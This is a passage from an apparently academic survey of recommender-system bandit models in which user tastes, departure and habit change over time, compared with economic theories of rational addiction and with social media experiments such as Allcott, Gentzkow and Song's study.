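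A simple explanation made users much less likely to leave when interventions rotated. In a third experiment with 93 people, some saw a message that named each new intervention and reminded them that HabitLab varies what it shows. After a week, 21% of them had left, compared with 56% of those who didn't see the message. The message had no detectable effect on time spent. In a bandit model, the risk that a user leaves therefore depends on how the service presents its choices as well as on the choices themselves.

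### Whether the threat of departure protects users

A service that can lose users has a strong reason to avoid disappointing them. In the opening example, recommendations with $p=0.6$ instead of 0.8 reduce a service's clicks per round by a quarter, but its lifetime clicks by over 60%. However, this incentive can fail to protect users who are worth less to the service than others.

In an example from Keinan and Ben-Porat, half the users are type 1 and half are type 2. A niche category appeals to 95% of type 1 users but only 10% of type 2 users, while a popular category appeals to about 80% of each type. The table gives the expected number of likes per user.

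| What the service recommends | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the popular category | 3.76 | 4.26 | 4.01 |
| Always the niche category | 19.00 | 0.11 | 9.56 |

The best plan always recommends the niche category, so 90% of type 2 users leave after one recommendation. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average number of likes "social welfare", but it is highest when the service gives up on half its users. The share who like the niche category rises from 53% in the first round to 87% in the second because most type 2 users have left, so a survey of the remaining users would be misleading.

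The incentive also weakens if people stay despite being dissatisfied. Suppose a user keeps opening an app out of habit and stops only for outside reasons, such as getting a new phone. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8 then increases her lifetime clicks by only a third. A service may even gain by making dissatisfied users less likely to leave. An addictive format with $p=0.6$ yields 15 lifetime clicks if only 10% of users leave after a round without a click, compared with 8 for the format with $p=0.8$ in the opening example. A low departure rate has the same effect in the formula whether it comes from trust, habit or a lack of alternatives.

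Retention data have the same limitation. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, define retention as the active choice to use a platform, measured, for example, by the number of daily users. Someone who opens an app every day and regrets it counts as retained. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and that adding measures of quality can increase it further. But changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A rise in retention is therefore weak evidence that users are better off, although undetected effects may still matter.

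Leaving can also be a good outcome. One person uninstalled HabitLab after realising that they spent less than half an hour a day on Facebook and had no addiction to treat. A reward that counts every departure as a loss would favour keeping such people. The Facebook interventions that drove away the fewest HabitLab users only showed the time spent, and they were among the least effective.

Platforms can ask users directly whether a recommendation was worth their time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with seven platforms, five of which used survey questions about individual items to train their ranking systems. Few people see such questions, so the platforms predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. For evaluation, a service can use the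 actual answers instead, and it should also survey a random sample of the people who have left.

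## Checking what an engagement-maximising policy does to tastes

A service can raise engagement by finding out what a user likes or by changing what she likes. A policy that maximises total engagement does whichever raises engagement more, and a designer can't tell from the total which it did. To find out, the designer has to derive the policy from the assumed dynamics and then track the user's tastes while the policy runs.

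Suppose a user clicks on news with a constant probability of 0.7. She clicks on a game with probability 0.4 at first, but each showing raises this by 0.05, up to 0.95. The game is a rising arm and the click probability for news never changes, so the best plan shows only one of them. We can find it by comparing the expected total clicks from showing only news with those from showing only the game.

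| Rounds | Clicks from news | Clicks from the game | Clicks from the game if her liking had stayed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.25 | 4 |
| 30 | 21 | 25.2 | 12 |

Recommending the game earns more clicks than recommending news if there are at least 14 rounds, so over 30 rounds the optimal policy cultivates a taste that the user did not have. It earns more clicks than news only because it changes her tastes. With her original tastes, the same recommendations would have earned 9 fewer clicks than news (last column). A greedy policy would show her news throughout and leave her tastes as they were.

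The game can earn more clicks than news even if users stay for only ten rounds on average, because some stay much longer. If users have a 10% chance of leaving after each round, the game earns an average of 7.09 clicks, against 7.0 for news.

The same check works for larger models:

1. Compute the best policy for several horizons.
2. Run it on simulated users who start with realistic tastes, and record their tastes at the end as well as the reward. Do the same for a greedy policy and a random one.
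3. Score each sequence of recommendations again with tastes frozen at their starting values. The difference is the engagement that comes from changed tastes.
4. Repeat all this with other plausible rules for how tastes change.

### Three psychological effects as update rules

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) offers three such rules, each based on an effect from psychology. Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as we encounter them more often. Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat behaviour that had good consequences and avoid behaviour that had bad ones. Hedonic adaptation is the return of enjoyment to a baseline after a change.

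In their models, a vector $\pi_t$ describes the user's tastes and a vector $v$ describes each item. Her expected rating of the item is the inner product $\pi_t\cdot v$. After the service shows item $v_t$, her tastes change by

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mere exposure:}\quad & \pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,(v_t-\pi_t)\\
\text{operant conditioning:}\quad & \pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,|u_t|\,\big(\operatorname{sgn}(u_t)\,v_t-\pi_t\big)\\
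\text{hedonic adaptation:}\quad & \pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,(\bar\pi-\pi_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change, and $\bar\pi$ is a fixed baseline. The surprise $u_t$ is the arctangent of the current rating minus a weighted average of past ratings, in which recent ones count more. (The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts its own explanation that pleasant surprises attract the user.)

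With $\gamma=0.1$, an item vector of length 1 and a current rating of 0.4, mere exposure raises the rating to 0.46, a tenth of the way to 1. The same update shrinks the user's liking for everything unrelated. If she rated an unrelated news item 0.7, her rating falls to 0.63 after one showing of the game and to 0.24 after ten. The psychological effect is only that people come to like what they see. The loss of other tastes comes from the equation, so a designer who doubts that loss would need a different equation.

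The rule for operant conditioning is also asymmetric. If a user's past ratings average 0.5, an item she rates 0.8 gains about 0.006 from the pleasant surprise, while an item she rates 0.2 loses about 0.035. The two surprises are equally large, but the second pulls her towards $-v_t$, which is much further away. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not show this asymmetry.

### The evidence behind the rules

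Curmei and colleagues cite a review of 200 studies on mere exposure, but much of this research uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. They consider research on advertising and product design more relevant. In one experiment, Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield repeatedly showed people pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each additional exposure raised the proportions' attractiveness rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points.

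The difference between these two numbers greatly affects the optimal policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, they correspond to gains of about 0.033 and 0.005 per showing. The game in the opening example beats news if there are at least 20 rounds with the larger gain, or at least 123 with the smaller one. This assumes that attractiveness ratings translate directly into clicks and that the gains continue at the same rate up to 0.95. The experiment tested neither assumption.

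The evidence for hedonic adaptation includes studies of songs, paintings and stickers. Ratings of songs fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and ratings of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. In these studies, enjoyment faded during or after exposure, which satiation could explain equally well. In the update rule, by contrast, tastes drift back to the baseline at the same speed whatever the service shows.

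The link is weakest for operant conditioning. The classic experiments were on animals, and the closest study of consumers varied things like shipping costs in online shops. These studies measured behaviour, so concluding that tastes changed requires a further assumption.

### Policies that each effect favours

Under mere exposure, one can work out the reward of any sequence by applying the update repeatedly. Counting rounds from 0, the expected rating in round $t$ is

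$$(1-\gamma)^t\,\pi_0\cdot v_t+\gamma\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}(1-\gamma)^{t-1-s}\,v_s\cdot v_t.$$

If all item vectors have length 1, both terms are largest when the service always shows the item that the user liked best at the start. The greedy policy is then optimal, and it strengthens a taste that was already there. If the vectors differ in length, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to show everyone the item with the longest vector, whatever they liked at first. This is because the rating of an item that the service keeps showing tends to the squared length of its vector, so an item whose vector is 20% longer ends up with a rating 44% higher. The user's original tastes also fade, and with $\gamma=0.1$ they have only 4% of their initial weight after 30 rounds.

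Hedonic adaptation alone gives the service no influence over tastes, so it can do no better than the greedy policy. In combination with mere exposure, it can make cultivation unprofitable. Suppose each showing moves the user's liking for the game a share $a$ of the way to 1, while adaptation pulls it a share $h$ of the way back to 0.4. If the service always shows the game, her liking settles at

$$\frac{a+0.4\,h}{a+h},$$

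which exceeds the 0.7 for news only if $a$ is greater than $h$.

Curmei and colleagues simulated several fixed selection rules rather than computing optimal policies. Under mere exposure, both the greedy rule and a rule that always shows the same item drew the user's tastes to the item shown repeatedly, while random recommendations kept them near the centre. Softmax rules, which choose at random but favour items with higher predicted ratings, produced more engagement the more strongly they favoured those items, especially if exposure had a large effect. The patterns were similar when the simulated service knew the user's tastes exactly instead of estimating them from ratings.

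Under the operant conditioning model, the user's tastes cycled between enthusiasm and boredom. A greedy service keeps showing an item that pleasantly surprised the user, so she likes it more and also comes to expect more. Once her expectations have caught up, a slightly disappointing round makes her like it less. The next showing disappoints her further, and so on until she loses interest. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature they reviewed, so they may be an artefact of the model.

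The paper's most useful example is a recommender "with momentum", which recommends only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. In a simulation of mere exposure, it achieved both higher engagement and more diverse consumption than the softmax rules. If tastes are fixed, no rule can beat softmax on this trade-off. The momentum rule beats it by keeping the user's tastes moving, so that she consumes many kinds of items and likes each one when it is recommended. A team that monitored only engagement and diversity would prefer the momentum rule.

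Users may also notice such changes and resist them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who consume less to limit how far their opinions drift. Suppose the user in the opening example starts skipping every second game by the time her liking for it reaches 0.7. From then on the game yields at most 0.475 clicks per round, so news is better for every horizon.

### Menus and memory

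On many platforms, the user chooses from a menu, so the service can influence her choice but can't dictate it. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a service that shows $k$ of $n$ items in each round. The user's memory is the share of her past choices that went to each item. An unknown function turns this memory into a score for every item, and she picks each item on the menu with probability proportional to its score. If news has a score of 0.8 and the game 0.4, she picks news two times out of three on a menu of just these two. The service earns a reward that depends on the item she picks and can change arbitrarily over time.

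Agarwal and Brown prove that a service can't avoid linear regret against two ambitious benchmarks, even if it knows exactly how memory affects the scores. One benchmark is the best mix of choices the service could induce in a user with an evenly spread memory. In a version of their example with 10,000 rounds and menus of two items, only item 1 gives a reward in the first half, of 1 per choice. In the second half, only item 2 can give a reward, which is either 0 or 22 per choice, and the service doesn't know which in advance. The more the user has chosen item 1, the lower her score for item 2.

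The benchmark assumes that she picks each item half the time throughout. If the service gets her to pick item 1 in at most a third of the early rounds, and item 2 is worthless, the service falls short of the benchmark by at least 830. If she picks item 1 more often in those rounds, and item 2 gives a reward of 22, she will pick item 2 at most 45% of the time later, and the shortfall is at least 2,500. Like external regret, this benchmark counts rewards that become unattainable once the service starts to pursue them.

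The other benchmark is the best fixed probability distribution over menus. It is hard to match when an item gives a reward only in later rounds and the user likes it only if she has often chosen it before. The service would have to build up this taste before there is evidence of whether the item will ever give a reward. By then, her long memory of other choices makes her taste change too slowly.

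Sublinear regret becomes possible against mixes of choices that the service can induce whatever the user has chosen before. Early mistakes then can't put the benchmark out of reach. In a follow-up, Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, give a simple test for whether the service can induce a mix with shares $x_i$ when the current scores are $f_i$. It can do so exactly when

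$$k\,\frac{x_i/f_i}{\sum_j x_j/f_j}\le 1\quad\text{for every item } i.$$

The left side is roughly the share of rounds in which item $i$ has to be on the menu. With three items, menus of two and a target of one third each, scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 give left sides of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so the target is feasible. If the scores are instead 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the third item would have to be on the menu 1.6 times per round, which is impossible.

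Diverse mixes pass this test more easily because they don't require the user to pick any one item very often. If every score is always at least 0.05, a service with 1,000 items and menus of five can get the user to spread their choices evenly over any 500 items. Combining such spreads approximates any sufficiently diverse mix. Agarwal and Brown therefore see diversity and learning as helping each other. Their algorithm first estimates the score functions near an even memory, which works for functions such as low-degree polynomials, and then optimises the mix. Its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, but the bound also grows with the number of items. For 100 items, the bound is below the maximum possible loss only after about 100 million rounds.

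A service can still steer tastes under a diversity requirement, as the recommender with momentum shows. The benchmark can also be undemanding, because in some cases the best mix it allows includes the most rewarding item in only about one round in $n$.

The service can change the user's tastes much faster if her memory is discounted, meaning that the weight of each past choice is multiplied by $\rho$ every round. If she has already chosen news 1,000 times, she has to choose the game 1,000 times before it accounts for half of her memory under equal weights, but only 69 times with $\rho=0.99$.

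Under this kind of memory, Agarwal and Brown obtain sublinear regret against almost every mix of choices, including those concentrated on one item. They assume that an item's score stays roughly proportional to its share of memory, apart from a small minimum, and that the memory is long but much shorter than the horizon. Their best rate is again $T^{3/4}$, when the memory lasts about $\sqrt T$ rounds (for example, 100 rounds when the horizon is 10,000).

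For even shorter memories, one of their algorithms tests an item by including it in every menu for a long stretch and filling the other places with the items that have the least weight in the user's memory. The user gets used to the item because its competitors are always unfamiliar. So when users forget, a service can learn to profit by cultivating narrow tastes. Without the assumption about scores, finding the best self-sustaining mix is NP-hard, and if memory is short, some score functions prevent learning for a very long time.

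*Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) generalises this approach. Its main condition, local controllability, is that the service can keep the user's state where it is or move it to any nearby point. If the service also knows the dynamics, its regret against the best fixed state is of order $\sqrt T$. The guarantee thus applies to users the service can steer. Some condition of this kind is essentially necessary, because a service can't match the reward of a fixed state if it can't keep the user near that state.

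### When every choice affects the whole service

Content can also change a user's willingness to engage with anything on the service. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, model this with a single hidden state $q_t$ between 0 and 1, which they describe as the health of the system. Pulling arm $i$ gives an expected reward of $q_t r_i$ and changes the state to

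$$q_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,q_t+\lambda\,b_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the arm's reward when the state is 1, and $b_i$ is the level that the state approaches if the service keeps pulling the arm. The rate $\lambda$ controls how fast the state approaches that level. They call the model bandits with deterministically evolving states.

Suppose clickbait has $r=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, solid articles have $r=0.6$ and $b=1$, and $\lambda=0.1$. The state starts at 1. Over 30 rounds, clickbait alone earns 16.0 and solid articles alone earn 18.0. The best plan shows solid articles for 22 rounds and clickbait for the last eight, and earns 19.2. It leaves the user's state at 0.66, because rewards after round 30 don't count. A designer should therefore check the final state as well as the total, and solve the model with a longer horizon to see whether the switch to clickbait happens only because the model stops at round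 30.

At $\lambda=0$, past choices have no effect and the model is a standard bandit. At $\lambda=1$, the state depends only on the previous arm, and Khosravi and colleagues show that the best sequence repeats one arm or alternates between two. For example, if one arm has $r=1$ and $b=0$ and another has $r=0$ and $b=1$, alternating earns 0.5 per round in the long run, while repeating either arm earns nothing after the first round. Standard algorithms settle on one arm and can have linear regret.

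The table gives the regret against the best sequence for different rates, with examples for ten arms and 10,000 rounds. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Rate $\lambda$ | Order of the regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sqrt{KT}$ | 316 |
| About $1/T$ | Linear; the guarantee is about 63% of the best reward | – |
| Fixed, between 0 and 1 | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 1,000 |
| At least about $1-1/\sqrt T$ | $K\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |

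If $\lambda$ is one in a million, the state can fall by at most 1% over 10,000 rounds, so the service can ignore the change and use a standard algorithm. If $\lambda$ is one in 10,000, the state can fall to 0.37, but too slowly for the service to measure each arm's effect in time. Whether sublinear regret is possible in this case is an open question. For fixed rates, the bound has a further factor that grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. At $\lambda=0.001$ this factor is about 19, which makes the bound useless for 10,000 rounds.

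For intermediate rates, the algorithm first restores the state by repeatedly pulling the arm with the highest $b_i$, then estimates $r_i$. In the example, it takes 24 solid articles to bring the state from 0.4 to within 0.05 of 1. To estimate $b_i$, the algorithm pulls arm $i$ until the state settles and then measures the reward. Measuring the harm from clickbait therefore requires showing it to the user repeatedly, which lowers the user's state.

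### What has been observed in users

This last model has some support from a real platform. Khosravi and colleagues based the update rule on experiments by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who showed randomly chosen Google users a different mix of ads and compared their click rates with a control group's over time. The change in click rates followed the curve $\alpha(1-e^{-\beta t})$, which the update rule predicts if the service keeps pulling one arm. The experiments are evidence that past ads affect people's later willingness to click on them, but they don't show that the same rule holds for news or games, or that one state multiplies the appeal of all content equally.

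Curmei and colleagues did not test their rules on platform data or claim that the rules would fit such data well. Agarwal and Brown's results are theorems about assumed score functions. The claim that an engagement-maximising policy cultivates new tastes therefore depends on the assumption that exposure raises liking enough, and for long enough, to make up for the early losses.

A lasting rise in engagement isn't enough to show that a policy changed users' tastes, because the recommender may have changed instead. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which engagement stayed higher after a short campaign that promoted one category of content. The proposed explanation is that the recommender learned from users' reactions during the campaign and changed what it showed them.

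Users may also have discovered a taste they already had, and this changes which policy is best. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, a monopolist platform that must keep its recommendations stable favours widely consumed goods if people are too pessimistic about what they will like, and goods poorly represented in past consumption if they are too optimistic.

A service can separate changes in users from changes in the recommender by assigning exposure at random. It later offers the exposed and unexposed groups the same menus, chosen without using their recent behaviour. If the exposed group still picks the game more often, the users have changed in some way. The earlier comparison of expected and actual enjoyment can then help show whether the taste is new or discovered.

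## Comparing the models with economic theories of habit and addiction

Long before recommender systems existed, economists were modelling goods whose past use changes present demand. In their best-known theory, the user makes her own choices, and she knows how each use will affect her later and plans for it. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) apply this theory to cigarettes and heroin, but also to music, television, work and religion.

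In their model, a person's utility at any moment is $u(y,c,S)$, where $c$ is her consumption of the addictive good, $y$ is her consumption of everything else and $S$ is a stock of past consumption. She maximises

$$\int e^{-\sigma t}\,u(y,c,S)\,dt,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=c-\delta S,$$

within a lifetime budget. The rate $\sigma$ measures how heavily she discounts the future, and $\delta$ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. In discrete rounds, this is the decaying stock from the table of reward states. The function $u$ itself never changes, in keeping with Stigler and Becker's earlier claim that tastes are stable.

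An addiction is harmful if a larger stock of past consumption lowers utility or earnings, as with heroin, and beneficial if it raises them, as jogging may. A rational consumer of a harmful good therefore considers its full price, the money price plus the value of the future harm.

### When past use raises present demand

A larger stock has two opposing effects on a smoker's demand. It makes another cigarette more attractive, but it can also make any further addition to the stock more harmful. For quadratic utility, Becker and Murphy show that past use raises present consumption when

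$$(\sigma+2\delta)\,\alpha_{cs} > -\alpha_{ss}.$$

$\alpha_{cs}$ measures how much each unit of stock adds to the value of another cigarette, and $-\alpha_{ss}$ measures how quickly the harm from each extra unit of stock grows as the stock increases. This condition is called adjacent complementarity, and a person who meets it is potentially addicted.

Suppose $\alpha_{cs}=0.5$, $\alpha_{ss}=-0.4$ and $\sigma=0.1$. If $\delta=0.5$, the left side is 0.55 and the condition holds. If the effects of smoking fade more slowly, with $\delta=0.2$, the left side is 0.25 and the condition fails. Past smoking then reduces present smoking, because the growing harm stays with her for longer. A higher $\sigma$ makes the condition easier to meet, so impatient people are more prone to addiction.

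### Thresholds, abrupt quitting and binges

Consumption is in a steady state when it exactly replaces the part of the stock that fades, so that $c=\delta S$. If complementarity is strong enough, this state is unstable. A slightly larger stock raises consumption by more than is needed to replace the loss, so both keep growing, while with a slightly smaller stock both fall towards zero.

This happens in a simplified version where a woman either smokes or doesn't in each round. Her stock $s$ becomes $0.5(s+1)$ if she smokes and $0.5s$ if she doesn't. Smoking gives her pleasure worth $s$ and costs 0.18 in money, while the stock does harm of $0.88s$ whether she smokes or not. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of smoking adds future harm worth 0.72, so its full price, including the money, is 0.90.

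| Stock now | Total utility if she always smokes | Total utility if she never smokes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.82 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.73 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −1.60 |

The best plan is to smoke in every round if the stock is above 0.45 and never to smoke if it is below. A woman who has never smoked is better off not starting. But if friends pressure her into smoking once, her stock rises to 0.5, and she is better off continuing than stopping. Becker and Murphy use this mechanism to explain how a temporary event, such as the stress of fighting in Vietnam, can leave someone permanently addicted. The mechanism also explains why many people either abstain from cigarettes or smoke a lot.

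The same threshold can make a smoker quit abruptly. If the money price rises from 0.18 to 0.30, the full price becomes 1.02. If her starting stock is at most 1, the pleasure from smoking never exceeds 1, so she stops at once even if she smokes heavily. Cutting down gradually would be worse for her, because each cigarette is worth less when she smokes fewer before and after it.

Binges require a second stock. In Becker and Murphy's example of overeating, a habit of eating builds and fades quickly and makes a person want more food, while weight builds and fades slowly and makes her want less. Eating rises with the habit until her weight is high enough to curb it. She then eats less, the habit weakens, and she keeps eating little until her weight is low enough for the cycle to start again.

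### From a consumer who plans to a platform that plans

Most parts of the theory have a counterpart in a bandit model.

| Rational addiction | Bandit with reward dynamics |
|---|---|
| Amount consumed, $c$ | A pull, which is all or nothing |
| Stock $S$, fading at the rate $\delta$ | Stock $z_{i,t}$, of which a share $\rho$ remains each round |
| Utility $u(y,c,S)$ | Expected reward $f_i(z_{i,t})$ |
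| Discount rate $\sigma$ | Discount factor $\beta$ |
| Future harm or benefit in the full price | Effect of a pull on later rewards, which a greedy policy ignores |
| Adjacent complementarity | A pull now makes a later pull more worthwhile |
| The consumer plans for her own utility | The platform plans for the reward it records |

The main difference is in the last row. In the smoking example, a consumer who ignored the future would smoke whenever her stock exceeded 0.18, while one who plans ahead would smoke only when it exceeded 0.45. A platform that earns money from every use would want her stock to exceed 0.45. If it offers her the first use for free and she foresees the consequences, she refuses, because accepting would lower her total discounted utility by 0.64. But if the platform can start the next video itself, she may never make that choice, and afterwards it is in her interest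 to continue.

The two kinds of model also treat abstinence differently. In most of the bandits discussed so far, an idle arm contributes nothing to the reward. In the smoking example, the stock keeps doing harm when she doesn't smoke, which is partly why quitting is hard. A bandit can represent this only if the stock from one arm also lowers the rewards of the others.

### Satiation and habit in the same person

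Becker and Murphy's single stock combines all the effects of past use. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, separate a satiation level $y_t$ from a habit level $r_t$, the amount of consumption that a person has come to expect. Consuming $x_t$ gives her

$$v(y_t+x_t-r_t)-v(y_t),$$

where $v$ is a value function, and the two levels then change to

$$r_{t+1}=\alpha x_t+(1-\alpha)r_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=\gamma\,(y_t+x_t-r_t).$$

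With $\alpha=0$ and no initial habit, only satiation remains, and it builds and fades as in rebounding bandits. With $\gamma=0$ and no initial satiation, only habit remains.

The table shows what happens in the second period to someone who consumed one unit in the first, with both levels starting at zero. For illustration, a gain of $x$ is worth $\sqrt x$, a loss of $x$ is worth $-2\sqrt x$, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 0.5 where they apply.

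| Model | Utility from another unit | Utility from none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Habit only | 0.71 | −1.41 | 2.12 |
| Satiation only | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.29 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

Her willingness to consume each unit depends on the value in the last column, and the second column gives her enjoyment of it. Under habit alone, she wants the second unit about twice as much as the first but enjoys it less. With both effects, she wants the second unit exactly as much as the first, so a log of her choices would show no change, even though she enjoys it less than a third as much.

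Habit can also reduce satiation, because only consumption above the expected level adds to $y$. In Baucells and Sarin's example, someone used to classical music can listen to it all day, while a newcomer soon tires of it. They expect satiation to matter over short intervals and habit over long ones. The published version, *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation*, emphasises the resulting trade-off between seeking variety and keeping acquired habits.

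Baucells and Sarin find that people who choose consumption one period at a time, much as a greedy policy does, get substantially less total utility than people who follow a plan. People may also expect their current satiation and habits to change more slowly than they do. This error, called projection bias, makes them overestimate how much a permanent rise in consumption will improve their lives.

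### Testing for rational addiction

A consumer who plans ahead should smoke less today if she learns that cigarettes will cost more next year, because smoking today would make smoking more attractive to her next year. A myopic consumer would not cut back until the price rose. Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, consider the prediction about consumers who plan "largely borne out" by later research.

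The standard test estimates

$$c_t=a_0+a_1c_{t-1}+a_2p_t+a_3c_{t+1}+\text{noise},$$

where $p_t$ is the price. A positive $a_1$ counts as evidence of addiction, and a positive $a_3$ as evidence that people look ahead. Chaloupka compared the theory with myopic and non-addictive alternatives in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), using a national health survey of American adults. He concluded that smoking is addictive and that smokers are not myopic. A permanent price rise of 10% would reduce smoking by 2.7% to 3.8% in the long run. Younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others.

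However, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) found that the standard test also detects rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges. Their simulations show that this is likely whenever consumption changes slowly from year to year. For example, if milk is not addictive but 80% of any deviation from average consumption carries over to the next year, a regression of each year's consumption on the years before and after gives both a coefficient of about 0.49, even if prices play no role. The following year helps to predict the current one only because the two are correlated.

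Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, defend the theory and attribute the paradox to the test. They replace next year's consumption with next year's price. In the same Canadian data, a higher future price was associated with lower current cigarette consumption (coefficient −0.140, standard error 0.015). For milk, eggs and oranges, the coefficient was not significantly different from zero.

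This is a better test, but the result for milk is less clear than their verdict of "No" suggests. The estimate is 0.285 with a standard error of 0.169, so it is 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the test counts a coefficient of either sign as evidence of looking ahead. Even the cigarette result can't establish that smokers carry out a consistent plan. Dragone and Raggi note that Gruber and Kőszegi's version of the theory, in which people have self-control problems, leads to a solution of the same form, so the data can't sharply distinguish the two.

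### Objections and replies

Whether smokers plan consistently matters for policy. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, points out that if addicts are gradually carrying out a rational plan, addiction needs no more government attention than any other consumption choice. But if people smoke more than they want to, there is a case for helping them stop.

The philosopher Jon Elster argues that theories of this kind have an incoherent view of preferences and don't fit addicts who are ambivalent and want more control over themselves. Røgeberg goes further in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), where he calls rational addiction theories empirically unfalsifiable and says that economists justify their wildly inaccurate assumptions with ad hoc stories. In a letter that Gelman (2009) published in *Ole Rogeberg writes*, he ridicules the idea that people inject heroin at increasing rates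 because they have worked out that this is optimal.

Becker and Murphy anticipated part of this criticism. Addicts can be unhappy in their model, since a divorce or the loss of a job may have led to the addiction, but they would be even unhappier without the drug. In their view, a smoker who says she wants to quit but can't is like a single person who wants to marry but can't. The smoker will quit once she finds a method whose long-term benefits outweigh its short-term drawbacks. This reply explains failed attempts to quit, but not why someone would pay to restrict her own future choices, which a consistent planner has no reason to do.

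Another defence gives up some of the assumptions. Smith and Tasnádi see some truth in the psychological criticisms, but note that the rival theories they review keep adjacent complementarity. Smith and Tasnádi explain it biologically, arguing that a tendency to form habits was useful in the environments where humans evolved but becomes harmful with modern drugs. Røgeberg himself has offered a limited defence. *A defence of absurd theories in economics* (Nordberg and Røgeberg, 2005) accepts false assumptions as a way of summarising known facts, as long as economists derive only what follows from those facts. On that view, economists can use the stock equation to predict how demand responds to past use without concluding that the resulting behaviour is good for the consumer.

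### An experiment on social media

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested separately for habit formation, foresight and self-control problems. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads, and recorded their screen time with an app. The experiment ran from March to July 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

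A randomly chosen quarter of participants were paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period, up to $150. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Separately, a random 60% could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most participants could not override a limit immediately.

| Three-week period | Effect of the payments on daily use |
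|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payments | −5 minutes |
| During the payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Directly after the payments | −19 minutes |
| The following three weeks | −12 minutes |

The lasting reduction is good evidence of habit formation, because the payments were randomly assigned and had ended. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the habit stock remains after three weeks, so it halves in about 12 days. They can't say whether the stock represents a habit in the psychological sense. People's connections with friends could also weaken when neglected, which would have the same effect.

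Participants also knew that the effect would last, and their predictions of later use closely matched what happened. If they had acted on this knowledge, they would have cut back before the payments began to make the paid reduction easier, and the effect would have been largest just before the payments. But the five-minute reduction occurred mostly in the first half of that period. In the second half, the reduction was only about two minutes, compared with the 16 that the model predicts for fully forward-looking people. Contrary to Becker and Murphy's theory, participants foresaw the habit but largely ignored it when deciding how much to use their phones.

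The time limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use in the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This is evidence that people have self-control problems and recognise them, at least in part, although they still underestimated their use in the next period by about 4%.

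Both treatments reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of the phone. The payments slightly improved an index of well-being, mainly through better concentration, but neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. About half of the time saved by the limits went to other apps on the phone.

### How much use comes from self-control problems

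Allcott and colleagues estimate the long-run effect of self-control problems using a model with a decaying stock of past use. They add a temptation term that makes people use apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Becker and Murphy's theory is the special case with no temptation and full attention to habits.

The calculation starts with the first three weeks of the limits, when use fell by 24 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed all temptation. In their model, each minute of steady daily use builds a stock that adds another 0.49 minutes of use. Those 0.49 minutes add 0.24 more, and so on, so that the total effect is

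$$24.3\times\frac{1}{1-0.49}\approx 48\ \text{minutes a day},$$

or 31% of the original 153 minutes.

About half of this estimate therefore comes from the model rather than from a measured effect of the limits. If habits amplify self-control problems in this way, the effect of the limits should have grown as the stock shrank, but it declined slightly. Allcott and colleagues point out this conflict and suggest that motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Most of their alternative assumptions give estimates above 31%, but these also rely on the model.

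The sample and setting add further uncertainty. The participants volunteered during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. The model also leaves out how one person's use affects another's. If people use social media partly because their friends do, self-control problems could account for more use across a population.

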